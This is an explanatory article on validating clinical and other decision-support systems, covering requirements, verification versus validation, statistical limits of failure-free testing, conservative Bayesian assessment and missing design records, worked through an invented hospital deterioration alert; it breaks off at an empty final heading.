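# Validating decision-support systems: requirements set in design and checks made afterwards

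## What does it mean to validate a decision-support system?

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. A typical example is a hospital deterioration alert, which uses a patient's recorded pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and similar data to estimate the chance that the patient will soon become critically ill, and warns a nurse or doctor when the estimate passes a set level. In an airliner, collision-avoidance equipment tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilots to climb or descend. Both systems only give advice. The nurse or doctor may decide that the patient is fine, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

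Medicine has many such systems, most of them simpler. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on which of them count as medical devices, lists alerts and reminders, standard sets of orders for a given condition, summaries of patient data, documentation templates and help with diagnosis. A vaccination reminder and an alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) both fit that list, but they differ in how much harm a wrong output can do and how much time there is to catch it.

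The person who makes the decision is an imperfect safeguard. People tend to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, which is known as automation bias. They follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system did not prompt them. According to FDA, this bias is stronger in urgent situations, when there is no time to weigh other information. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the Iraq war in which the decision-support software of the Patriot missile system identified allied jets as enemy aircraft. The operators approved the attack it recommended, and American and British pilots died. People who have seen a system make an error may also reject its good advice. Testing the software alone is therefore not enough to validate a decision-support system, because the outcome also depends on how the user responds to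 it.

### Accuracy without requirements

Some deterioration alerts are simple enough to work out on paper. One is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a public method from Britain's Royal College of Physicians. Others are learned models. Their developers collect past patient records, mark which patients deteriorated, and use a training algorithm to adjust the model until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. One is the Epic Deterioration Index, which the health-records company Epic sells with its software and which produces a new score every 15 minutes. When *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* compared the index with NEWS, Epic had not published its structure, its parameters or how the company trained it.

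Giving a decision-support system something to maximise does not fully specify what it must do for the people who will use it. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, a survey of open problems in autonomous systems, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) observe that machine-learning applications often have optimisation and efficiency measures instead of quality requirements tied to users' needs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who have long worked on safety-critical computing, likewise complain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that AI systems often lack explicit requirements.

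The gap matters because every way of showing that a system deserves trust, from ordinary testing to mathematical proof, compares the system with some statement of what it should do. Abeywickrama and colleagues also show how a high accuracy figure can mislead. A diagnostic model may take a "shortcut", reaching its score through irrelevant variables in the data instead of signs of the disease, and they point to models that detect COVID-19 in chest images. If the test records contain the same irrelevant patterns, such a model scores the same as one that recognises the disease.

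### The terms

The words for these checks come from systems engineering. The examples in the right-hand column are made up, and all concern a deterioration alert.

| Term | Meaning | For a deterioration alert |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A statement of what a system must do or must not do, precise enough for someone to check | "Flag at least 80% of patients who later need intensive care, at least four hours beforehand" |
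| Operational domain | The stated conditions of intended use | Adult medical and surgical wards; no children, no maternity patients |
| Robustness | Keeping acceptable behaviour when inputs or conditions vary within stated limits | The score stays usable when one laboratory result is missing |
| Verification | Checking that a system meets its stated requirements | Running the alert on records kept out of training and counting the flagged patients |
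| Validation | Checking that a system, and its requirements, serve the intended use | Finding out whether nurses get warnings they can act on, and whether patients benefit |
| Assurance case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use; a safety case when the claim is safety | A document that leads from test results, ward trials and staff training to the claim that the alert is safe enough for adult wards |
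| Certification | A formal finding by an authority or accredited body that the required evidence exists | An outside body examines the file and issues a certificate |

In *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). They warn that other authors use these terms differently. In medicine, for example, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, on an alert called eCART, uses "validation" for measuring how well the scores separate patients in records outside the training data. An engineer would call most of that verification, or simply testing. When a vendor calls an alert "validated", a hospital should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

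Validating a decision-support system requires a stated operational domain and stated limits for robustness, because accuracy can depend heavily on the inputs. Salehi and colleagues built a face-matching aid for identity checks, of the kind that airport security staff use. The algorithm was right on 95% of its test data. When the researchers tested it on pairs of photographs that people find hard, largely from a database of siblings, accuracy fell to about 56%, not far above guessing on a two-way choice. Both figures are correct for the photographs tested. Without a stated domain, nobody can say whether the second figure shows a failure or comes from outside the system's intended use. Without stated limits, nobody can test a claim that the system is robust.

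The same experiments bear on the difference between trust, which is an attitude users have, and trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. They tested two versions each of the face matcher and a tool for summarising documents, with 177 subject-matter experts across the two tools. One version was rich in features recommended by a checklist from the US intelligence community, such as sources, uncertainty and alternatives, and the other was bare. The feature-rich versions generally earned higher checklist ratings, and those ratings correlated closely with reported trust, but higher ratings did not necessarily mean that the person and software performed the task better together. A survey in which nurses report that they trust an alert is therefore weak evidence that the alert is trustworthy.

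### Passing verification and failing validation

Suppose that the developers of a deterioration alert write a single requirement: on records kept out of training, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, must be at least 0.75. AUROC measures ranking. If $s_+$ is the score on a randomly chosen record that preceded a deterioration, and $s_-$ the score on a randomly chosen record that did not, then, ties aside,

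$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-).$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The threshold of 0.75 is realistic because, on one large set of past records, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports 0.834 for eCART's fifth version and 0.766 for NEWS.

An independent tester runs the alert and correctly measures an AUROC of 0.80, which meets the requirement, so the alert passes verification. On the ward, however, half of the warnings arrive within the last hour before the patient goes to intensive care, by which time the nurse has usually noticed and called a doctor. The requirement did not cover timing, and a high score in the final hour, when a failing patient is easy to recognise, raises the AUROC just as an early one does. The alert fails validation because the developers met a requirement that did not serve the nurse, and more testing against that requirement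 would not have revealed the problem.

Warning times on real wards do vary this much. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores over 362,926 patient encounters at several hospitals. At its high-risk threshold, Epic's index gave a median of one hour's warning, compared with eight hours for NEWS and eleven for eCART. NEWS, which needs no computer, also raised proportionately fewer false alarms than Epic's index. An hour's warning could still be useful, since the ideal warning time is unknown and probably depends on what staff have to do next. However, earlier data suggest that moving a patient to intensive care within four to six hours of the first signs may improve outcomes. Outsiders cannot see whether Epic's developers ever set a requirement for lead time, so these figures do not show whether the index passed its own verification. They do show that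 a hospital could buy a system that ranks patients respectably but gives staff very little warning.

A system can also fail verification and still be useful. An alert might miss a four-hour target by ten minutes, yet still help the ward staff. Someone then has to decide whether to change the alert or the target.

### An invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital has 50,000 admissions a year. In 1,000 of them (2%), the patient deteriorates, which here means an unexpected death, a resuscitation or an emergency move to intensive care. The hospital uses an alert that developers trained on past records to predict these events. When a patient's score passes a threshold, the alert messages a nurse, who decides whether to do nothing, take a new set of observations or call a doctor. The developers aimed for accurate prediction and wrote no safety requirements. No document specifies how many deteriorating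 patients the alert may miss, how early it must warn, how many false alarms the nurses can handle, which wards should use it, or what should happen when data are missing.

Accuracy alone cannot fill that gap. A program that never raised an alert would help nobody, yet it would be right about 49,000 of the 50,000 admissions, an accuracy of 98%. Suppose the alert catches 500 of the 1,000 deteriorating patients and one flagged patient in ten deteriorates. It then flags 5,000 patients a year, about 14 a day, and 4,500 of those flags are false. Such proportions are common. At its moderate-risk threshold, the fifth version of eCART had a sensitivity (the share of true cases that it flags) of 51.8% and a positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) of 9.0%, though those percentages are based on individual scores, not patients. At the high-risk threshold, the positive predictive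 value rose to 14.2% and the sensitivity fell to 38.6%.

Setting the threshold means trading missed patients against wasted visits to the bedside. Whether 14 messages a day is tolerable depends on how many nurses are on duty and what other work they leave undone to respond. In this hospital, a technician may have set the threshold by picking a convenient point on a curve. A written requirement would have given the nurses a specific statement to dispute before the alert went live.

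Testers can still run this alert on more records, watch it in use and compare patients' outcomes with and without it. They can also write the missing requirements now and check the alert against them. But they cannot change which data the developers collected, which kind of model they chose or which records they kept aside for testing. Being unable to change these choices is one half of the problem of validating a system whose developers built it without criteria for trustworthiness.

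When the criteria are written first, a program can, in the simplest case, check the system against them. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) expresses clinical decision logic in a small special-purpose programming language, with explicit constraints on the kind of knowledge the logic may rest on. A program then checks the logic against the constraints, whether or not a doctor can follow every internal step. The check is only as good as the constraints, so the constraints still need validating, but people can read them and argue over them. The invented alert can't be checked this way because it has only numerical weights fitted to old records, with no statement of what those weights should guarantee.

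### Three answers

People who work on these systems give three broad answers to the problem.

Some hold that developers must build trustworthiness in from the start, because later evidence cannot make up for choices about data, model and tests that they failed to make during design. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Electronic Identity Management Systems* (2025) argues this for digital identity systems and calls the approach "Trustworthiness by Design".

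Others are satisfied with good outcome evidence. In their view, how an alert was developed matters little if patients do better with it than comparable patients do without it. They can point to the deterioration-alert programme run by the health provider Kaiser Permanente. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* cites this programme among the early signs that such support can improve outcomes.

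Others would treat the model as untrusted and surround it with simpler, better-understood components that check its outputs and limit the damage when they are wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective, and in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) they urge engineers to pursue "safe use of AI" ahead of "safe AI".

The invented hospital's managers would spend their money differently depending on whom they believed. If trustworthiness has to come from design, they should send the alert back to its developers with a list of requirements, and perhaps expect a new model. If good outcomes are enough, they should pay for a trial, with the alert running on some wards and silent on others. Managers who favour containment would keep the alert as it is and add a plain rule beside it, such as one that calls a doctor to any patient whose blood pressure falls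 below a fixed value, whatever the alert's score.

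## How much can testing a finished system prove?

The managers of the invented hospital could start testing their alert immediately by running it on patients whose outcomes they know, or soon will, and comparing its warnings with those outcomes. Engineers call this black-box testing because it ignores how the model works inside. It needs no design documents or help from the developers, so it is the obvious choice for a system that came with neither. How much it can prove depends mostly on how rare a failure the testers want to rule out.

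### A run without failures

A demand is one occasion that calls for an output from the system. Suppose that the system fails on every demand with the same probability $p$, regardless of what happened on earlier ones. The chance of one success is then $1-p$, and the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure probability of $p$ or worse, the tester chooses $n$ so large that a system that bad would very probably have failed by then. For 95% confidence, its chance of a clean run must be no more than 5%:

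$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. For 99% confidence, the rule becomes $4.6/p$ because $\ln 0.01$ is about $-4.6$. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the same multiples for assessors of industrial systems. To show a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 demands, for example, an assessor needs 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%.

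Suppose the hospital wants to show that its alert misses fewer than 5% of deteriorating patients. Only these patients count as demands, because the alert cannot miss anyone else. With $p = 0.05$, the exact formula gives 58.4, so the alert must flag 59 deteriorating patients without missing one. The example assumes that 2% of admitted patients deteriorate, so the hospital would need about 2,950 admissions, which would take roughly three weeks.

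The invented alert, which misses half of its patients, would fail this test almost at once, since it has only a 3% chance of flagging five in a row. But good systems can also often fail a test that allows no misses. An alert that truly misses only 1% of patients has just a 55% chance of flagging all 59. The testers can make the test fairer by allowing a miss or two and enlarging the sample to match. They have to set the number of allowed misses in advance, since otherwise they could keep extending the test until the alert passed.

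| Misses allowed | Deteriorating patients to test | Admissions at 2% | Chance that an alert missing 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 | 87% |

These figures are for all the hospital's patients combined. Fifty-nine successes among mostly elderly surgical patients are weak evidence about young people with kidney disease, and a claim about that group needs 59 deteriorating patients from within it. If a group makes up a tenth of admissions and deteriorates at the usual rate, the hospital must wait for 29,500 admissions, about seven months. Making many such claims also raises the chance that at least one is wrong. To keep 95% confidence in ten group claims taken together, a cautious tester would want 99.5% confidence in each, which takes 104 deteriorating patients per group instead of 59.

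### One failure in a billion

The rule that is manageable for a hospital alert is impractical for flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure over a ten-hour mission may be only $10^{-9}$. Such a system runs for about $10^{10}$ hours on average before it fails, so a tester with a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years, and Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, remark that budgets rarely allow more than ten. Stopping at the first failure also gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate, so a useful test would take even longer.

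The wait is shorter for a system that receives inputs rarely. If a system gets $K$ inputs an hour during a mission of $t$ hours, it handles $Kt$ inputs in all. To keep the failure probability of the whole mission at $P$, each input may fail with a probability of about $P/(Kt)$, so a tester expects to try $Kt/P$ inputs before seeing a failure. If each trial takes a time $R$, the expected test time is

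$$D = \frac{R\,K\,t}{P}.$$

Butler and Finelli evaluated this for the same ten-hour mission and the same $P = 10^{-9}$, with each trial taking a tenth of a second.

| Inputs during use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

The paper warns against reading too much into the bottom rows of the table. The application determines how fast inputs arrive, so a tester cannot slow down a flight-control computer to make it easier to test. Slow systems also tend to do more work on each input. Someone must also decide whether each answer was right, which often takes far longer than producing it.

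Decision support is often near the favourable end of this range. The invented hospital has 1,000 deteriorating patients a year and a target miss rate of a few percent. A year without a miss would support a rate below 0.3%. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30 years without a miss, or one such year at 30 similar hospitals using the same version. Testing on old records is faster, because a computer can score thousands of past patients in an afternoon, but it only works if someone has already established what happened to those patients.

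Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a computer's dependability target should follow from an analysis of the larger system it serves. They give the example of robotic surgery, where a modest target may be enough because human surgeons already fail fairly often and a moderately dependable robot could lower the risk. Similarly, a ward whose nurses find most deteriorating patients anyway can benefit from an alert that misses some, provided the nurses keep looking. Pilots have much less time to notice an error in collision-avoidance advice, so that software may need a target closer to those of the aircraft's own controls.

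In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that their earlier work set a fixed limit on what testing can support. People often cite that work as proof that testing can never support a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ per demand. What testing can support, they write, depends on the system and on how much failure-free running is practical. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated test runs feasible. With that much data, they add, the main doubt shifts from sample size to whether the test equipment works properly and whether the test oracle, which tells the tester if an output was right, can be trusted.

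### Finding and fixing faults

Testers usually trace each failure to a fault, repair it and carry on. The gains in reliability shrink as testing continues, so projecting early improvement forward can overstate how soon a system will meet its target. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command-and-control system which had run for 6,380 units of time by its 40th failure, when the expected time to the next failure was about 289 units. By the 130th failure it had run for 74,364 units, and the expected time to the next was 1,054. Total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. This is probably because faults that cause frequent failures are found early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

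Butler and Finelli tried such a projection on six experimental programs. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the flight-control target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

A repair also weakens the evidence collected before it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse that fault might be. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the changed program for a long time without a failure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, raise the same objection to projecting safety trends for self-driving cars. A steadily falling failure rate does not mean that every update was an improvement, and the version about to go on the road has the least data.

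Retraining the hospital alert is a drastic repair. It can adjust every weight in the model and shift scores for patients unrelated to the original complaint, whereas a programmer who corrects one faulty line can often say which outputs will change. After retraining, the results from testing the old version on 59 patients count as evidence about the new version only if someone can argue that the new one is at least as good.

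### Relying on past use

Instead of running a new test, a vendor may point to years of use in many hospitals with no reported failures. Safety standards have "proven in use" routes for such evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance because colleagues who assess these claims kept meeting developers who wanted to put their operating hours into the formula and take the result. Their guidance sets conditions that the operating history must meet before the formula applies. Inputs must have the same distribution in the new use as in the old. Every failure must have been detected and recorded, with no false reports. The system's operation must be a series of independent trials with a constant chance of failure.

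Ladkin and Littlewood show how hard it is to prove reliability from past use with the example of a client who wants to run critical software on an existing operating system. The client has detailed logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of the function that matters. By the rule of $3/p$, that would support a rate below about three failures per 100 million hours. But an operating system keeps information from one input to the next, so the only plausible unit to count as a trial is a whole session, from start-up to shut-down, with all of its inputs and their timing. Hardly any session happens twice, and the logs hold only a sparse sample of the possible sessions. The figures carry over only if future use repeats exactly that sample, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone would demonstrate that it will. Sessions may not even be independent. The Linux kernel leaves part of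 its memory uncleared at start-up to seed a random-number generator, so traces of one session survive into the next.

Another of their examples is the maintenance mode that some critical software has for engineers. A particular combination of inputs switches it on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. The supplier sees no reason to include maintenance sessions in the operating history. If the new installation occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will fail there, even though its inputs otherwise match the history. Software can also have hidden dependencies. Developers once assured assessors that their software did not use satellite positioning signals, but when the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

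Taken literally, the condition of identical inputs would rule out nearly all evidence from wards, where no two winters are alike. Zhao and colleagues, however, regard independent trials with a constant failure probability as an acceptable approximation in many practical settings. How much the approximation matters depends on the limit set for the miss rate. Suppose an unusual combination of inputs affects one deteriorating patient in 1,000 and always makes the alert fail. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, which hardly matters if the limit is 5% but is ten times a limit of one in 10,000. The strict reading is therefore right for very demanding claims, but an assessor with a modest claim has some room for approximation.

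Repeated scores from a deterioration alert can easily be mistaken for independent tests. The Epic index scores each patient every 15 minutes, and a vendor could present all 96 daily scores as separate tests. But consecutive scores use nearly the same data about the same patient, so a model that is wrong about that patient will probably be wrong all day. Counting patients instead of scores removes most of the problem, though patients on one ward during one outbreak may still be similar to each other.

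Detecting every failure is harder still. If reviewers recognise only half of the alert's misses, then 59 patients without a recorded miss support a miss rate below 10%, not 5%. False alarms are also hard to identify, because when a nurse responds to a warning and the patient recovers, the warning may have been unnecessary or the response may have worked. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same problem in a car whose safety monitor triggers the brakes, where a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Researchers can use data from just before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it, but the answer then depends on the simulation.

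### Adding what the assessor already knows

The failure-free rule uses only the test results, so it makes no difference who built the system or how careful and well documented their work was. It also gives a weaker kind of confidence than many people assume. Strictly, 95% confidence means that an unacceptable system would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves explain it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, but to calculate that chance, an assessor has to say how likely various failure probabilities were before the test. The two readings nearly coincide if every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely, a strange assumption about a product that someone tried to make reliable.

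In Bayesian inference, the assessor states the starting point explicitly as a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible value of the unknown failure probability $X$, and then updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution. When the data contain few or no failures, details of the curve that the assessor chose for mathematical convenience can determine the answer.

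Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor makes two statements:

$$P(X \le \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad P(X \ge p_l) = 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the design target, the failure probability that the developers were trying to achieve, and $\theta$ is the prior confidence that they achieved it. The second statement sets a lower bound $p_l$ on the failure probability, because no real system is perfect. For example, a car's tyre can burst however good its software is. Infinitely many distributions satisfy these two statements. The method finds the one that least supports the claim, so any other distribution consistent with the assessor's statements supports it at least as much.

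Suppose that the claim is $X \le p$, with $p$ larger than $\varepsilon$, and that the system has handled $n$ demands without a failure. The worst distribution places its probability as follows. It must put $\theta$ somewhere at or below $\varepsilon$, and it does most damage to the claim at $\varepsilon$ itself, where a clean run is least likely. It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$. The claim is false there, but only just, so a clean run is as likely as it can be for an unacceptable system. It puts nothing between $\varepsilon$ and $p$, where the claim would be true. With only these two points left, Bayes' rule gives

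$$P(X \le p \mid n \text{ successes}) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the desired confidence $c$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of failure-free demands:

$$n = \frac{\ln\dfrac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}}{\ln\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}}.$$

The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds. The assessor starts with odds of $\theta$ to $1-\theta$ that the system is good, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Each success multiplies the odds by $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-p)$. For a claim of $p = 10^{-4}$ and a design target of $10^{-5}$, that factor is about 1.00009. An assessor who starts at even odds has to multiply them by 19, which takes 32,715 successes. Starting with a prior confidence of 0.1, the assessor has to multiply the odds by 171, and starting at 0.9, by about 2.1. The table gives the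 results and the same calculation for the hospital alert, assuming a design target of 1% missed patients.

| Starting point | Demands to show $p \le 10^{-4}$ | Deteriorating patients to show a miss rate of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Classical rule, no prior | 29,956 | 59 |
| Prior confidence 0.1 | 57,127 | 125 |
| Prior confidence 0.5 | 32,715 | 72 |
| Prior confidence 0.9 | 8,302 | 19 |

For the stricter claim, the conservative method requires as much testing as the classical rule when prior confidence is about 0.56, more when it is lower, and less when it is higher. At 0.95 it requires no testing, because the assessor already has the desired confidence, and the conclusion then depends entirely on the grounds for the prior. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers do,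 the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. With a design target 100 times better than human drivers, the conservative method requires 69 million miles for a prior confidence of 0.9 and 476 million for 0.1.

Testing cannot make up for a modest design target. If the assessor's prior beliefs say only that the failure probability is at most $10^{-5}$, no number of successes can support a claim of a lower one, because those beliefs don't rule out a probability of exactly $10^{-5}$. Even a slightly weaker claim of $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, with a prior confidence of 0.9 in the target, takes about 747,000 demands to support, compared with 272,000 by the classical rule.

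A single failure can also sharply increase the testing this method requires. For the claim of $10^{-4}$, with a prior confidence of 0.9 and a floor of $10^{-9}$, one failure during the test raises the requirement from about 8,300 demands to about 122,600. The classical requirement starts much higher but rises only to about 47,400. The difference arises because the failure changes the worst distribution. A sceptic can now argue that a good version of this system would almost never fail, so the failure probably came from a bad one. High prior confidence reduces the testing needed when no failures occur, but with so low a floor it can greatly increase the testing needed after a single failure.

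### Where prior confidence comes from

Zhao and colleagues would base prior confidence on how many similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. They suggest lowering this figure somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. Their best case is a simple safety component, such as one that stops a car when the main software malfunctions, which engineers have checked against carefully verified requirements. Salako and Muhammad add independent test results, robustness studies and the quality of the development process, and recommend structured interviews to turn experts' judgements into probabilities. They advise repeating the calculation with each value when experts can defend quite different ones.

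Even good documentation justifies less confidence in a system than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was little hard evidence of how well recommended development practices work, and that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. They found no agreement, even among users of a major safety standard, on how dependable a system can be assumed to be if it was built to that standard.

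A system without design records is much harder to validate. Its assessor cannot say which similar systems to compare it with, because nobody knows how the developers built it. There may be no design target, and an assessor who makes one up afterwards has little reason to think the developers met it. Old test results may mean little if some of the test patients were also in the training data. For the invented alert, a prior confidence of 0.1 might be too high.

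How much more testing a hospital needs when its prior confidence is lower depends on its target. For a miss rate of 5%, dropping from a prior confidence of 0.9 to 0.1 raises the sample from 19 deteriorating patients to 125, which means waiting for about 6,250 admissions instead of 950. Even a prior confidence of 0.01 requires only 183 patients, which takes a little over two months at 1,000 deteriorating patients a year. For a failure probability of $10^{-4}$, the same drop from 0.9 to 0.1 lengthens testing at that rate from about eight years to 57. A hospital can therefore largely make up for missing design records by testing more if its target is modest, but not if it is strict. Under a strict target, whether anyone can support the claim within a working lifetime depends on what the developers did and wrote down.

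An updated system needs more testing, because evidence about the old version counts for the new one only to the extent that the assessor trusts the change. Zhao and colleagues consider an update to the car that has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version must drive about 19 million failure-free miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the car must drive about 170 million, which is more than the original version needed. The requirement is higher because the assessor had a strong prior for the old version but has only an uncertain comparison to support the new one.

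All of these calculations assume that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system meets a design target of $10^{-5}$ and wants to claim $10^{-4}$, but suspects that successes may come in runs. As clean results accumulate, the assessor's guaranteed confidence rises at first and then falls, because a very long clean record begins to look like a sign that the test cases were too easy or that the oracle was missing failures. If the software might be completely free of faults, confidence does not fall, but it still has a ceiling. An assessor who sees a 70% chance that the software is fault-free and a 10% chance that successes come in runs can never get much beyond 87%. An alert based on a learned model of deterioration cannot realistically be considered fault-free,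 so a surprisingly clean record is worth investigating before relying on it.

### Failure logs without detail

Conservative methods can still mislead if the data leave out something important. In August 2026 Salako and Muhammad examined logs that record how often a system failed but not how. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car, which checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss). They compared an assessor whose log counts false alarms and misses separately with one whose log gives only the total. Both start 90% confident that the monitor meets a design target of about one failure in 10 billion decisions, and both want to finish 95% confident in a weaker limit.

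The two assessors reach the same conclusions as long as no failures occur, but after a single failure their conclusions can differ enormously. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. A sceptic who knows this can argue that a good monitor's rare failures would all be misses, so a monitor that raised a false alarm cannot be good. If nothing in the prior evidence contradicts the sceptic, guaranteed confidence drops to zero, and no amount of further testing restores it. The assessor with the coarse log cannot tell that the failure was a false alarm, and so calculates that a finite amount of further testing will be enough.

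The gap narrows when there is evidence that even a good monitor occasionally produces both kinds of failure, but it can remain large. If each kind has a tiny minimum probability and the failure follows about 900 billion successes, the assessor with the detailed log needs roughly ten trillion more successes. That is about a thousand times as many as the assessor with the coarse log would require, so the assessor with less information is wrongly more confident.

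These are worst-case results for invented targets, and Salako and Muhammad do not claim to have measured a real monitor. They also assume that the failures were labelled correctly. They propose that an assessor who knows only the total number of failures should repeat the calculation for every way of dividing that total between false alarms and misses (three calculations for two failures) and report the lowest confidence.

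The two kinds of error also affect hospital patients differently. The invented alert's 500 missed patients and 4,500 false alarms add up to 5,000 errors a year. An alert that missed all 1,000 deteriorating patients and raised 4,000 false alarms would have the same total. If the hospital recorded only the total and kept no patient-level records, nobody could later tell which of the two alerts it had used.

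## What is missing when a system was built without stated requirements?

The calculations above assume that testers can tell a right output from a wrong one, that the test patients resemble the patients the alert is for, and that no test patients were in the training data. Developers who work from written requirements usually leave records that help to check these assumptions. The invented hospital has no such records, which makes its alert what engineers call software of unknown pedigree. The hospital can replace some of the missing information with extra work, but some of it can't be recovered.

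### Which outputs were right

Checking a system's outputs requires a test oracle, which is a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. For a pocket calculator, the oracle is arithmetic. For a deterioration alert, the obvious oracle is the patient's record, and a warning counts as right if the patient then deteriorated.

This oracle marks a good warning as a false alarm whenever prompt treatment kept the patient out of intensive care. The hospital wants to know what would have happened without the treatment, but it can only record what happened with it. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias and argues that choosing better labels cannot completely solve it. The mismatch also affects training, because a model that learns from such records will tend to rate similar patients as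 low risk.

Doctors can recover much of the missing oracle by reading a sample of charts and judging whether each warning was justified. If two doctors each spend 15 minutes per chart on 500 charts, the review takes 250 hours in total. They must first agree on what counts as a justified warning, and the definition they choose is a requirement written years late. Agreeing may be difficult because, as Abeywickrama and colleagues point out, much diagnostic expertise in medicine has historically not been codified. The hospital can also run the alert silently for a while so that its warnings do not influence care, although nurses will still treat patients they are worried about for other reasons.

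### Which patients the alert is for

The developers may have meant the alert for adults on medical wards, or they may never have thought about which patients it was for. Either way, the hospital can define its own operational domain and test the alert on each group of patients within it. This is probably the easiest missing requirement to replace, though every added group needs its own test patients.

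The hospital has to write down the domain before it tests the alert. If it tests first and then defines the domain as the wards where the alert passed, some wards will be included only by chance. An alert that is just short of acceptable on each of 20 wards will pass on about one of them when tested at 95% confidence.

### Where the training data came from

Developers always leave some patients out, and their choices affect what the model can learn. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a man treated for prostate cancer would be alive ten years later. They used data on 85,432 patients diagnosed in 2004 or 2005, taken from a US national cancer database. They dropped men who were alive when last seen but had less than ten years of follow-up, and kept men who died within the ten years.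 On its own, that rule makes death look more common than it was, but after all the filters, the remaining men seemed generally healthier than those in the original data.

Because Vallon and colleagues published these filters, a doctor can ask whether the model suits a patient diagnosed today, or one with several other illnesses. Someone with only the finished model could not work out the filters, because the model contains no record of the people its developers excluded. If the vendor has lost that record too, nobody can reconstruct it. Testers can still look for weak spots by trying the model on different groups of patients. They might find, for instance, that the hospital's alert performs badly on dialysis patients, but they would not know whether the training data included too few of them or recorded them wrongly, and those faults need different fixes.

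### Whether the old test was independent

A vendor's accuracy figure means little if information about the test answers reached the model during training, which is called data leakage. The same patient may appear in both the training and the test records. An input may also reveal the outcome, such as a request for an intensive-care bed that staff entered minutes before the transfer. Both kinds of leakage raise the measured AUROC without making the alert more useful on the ward. Unless the developers listed how they used each record, no one can later show that the vendor's figure was free of leakage.

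The hospital can discard the old figure and measure a new one on patients first admitted after the developers froze the model, who cannot have been in the training data. The alert should score these patients live, because completed records may include entries that staff made later and backdated. For a modest target, this takes weeks. But the new test replaces only the figure. If the developers used a leaky score to choose the inputs and model type, those choices remain in the product.

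### Why the developers did what they did

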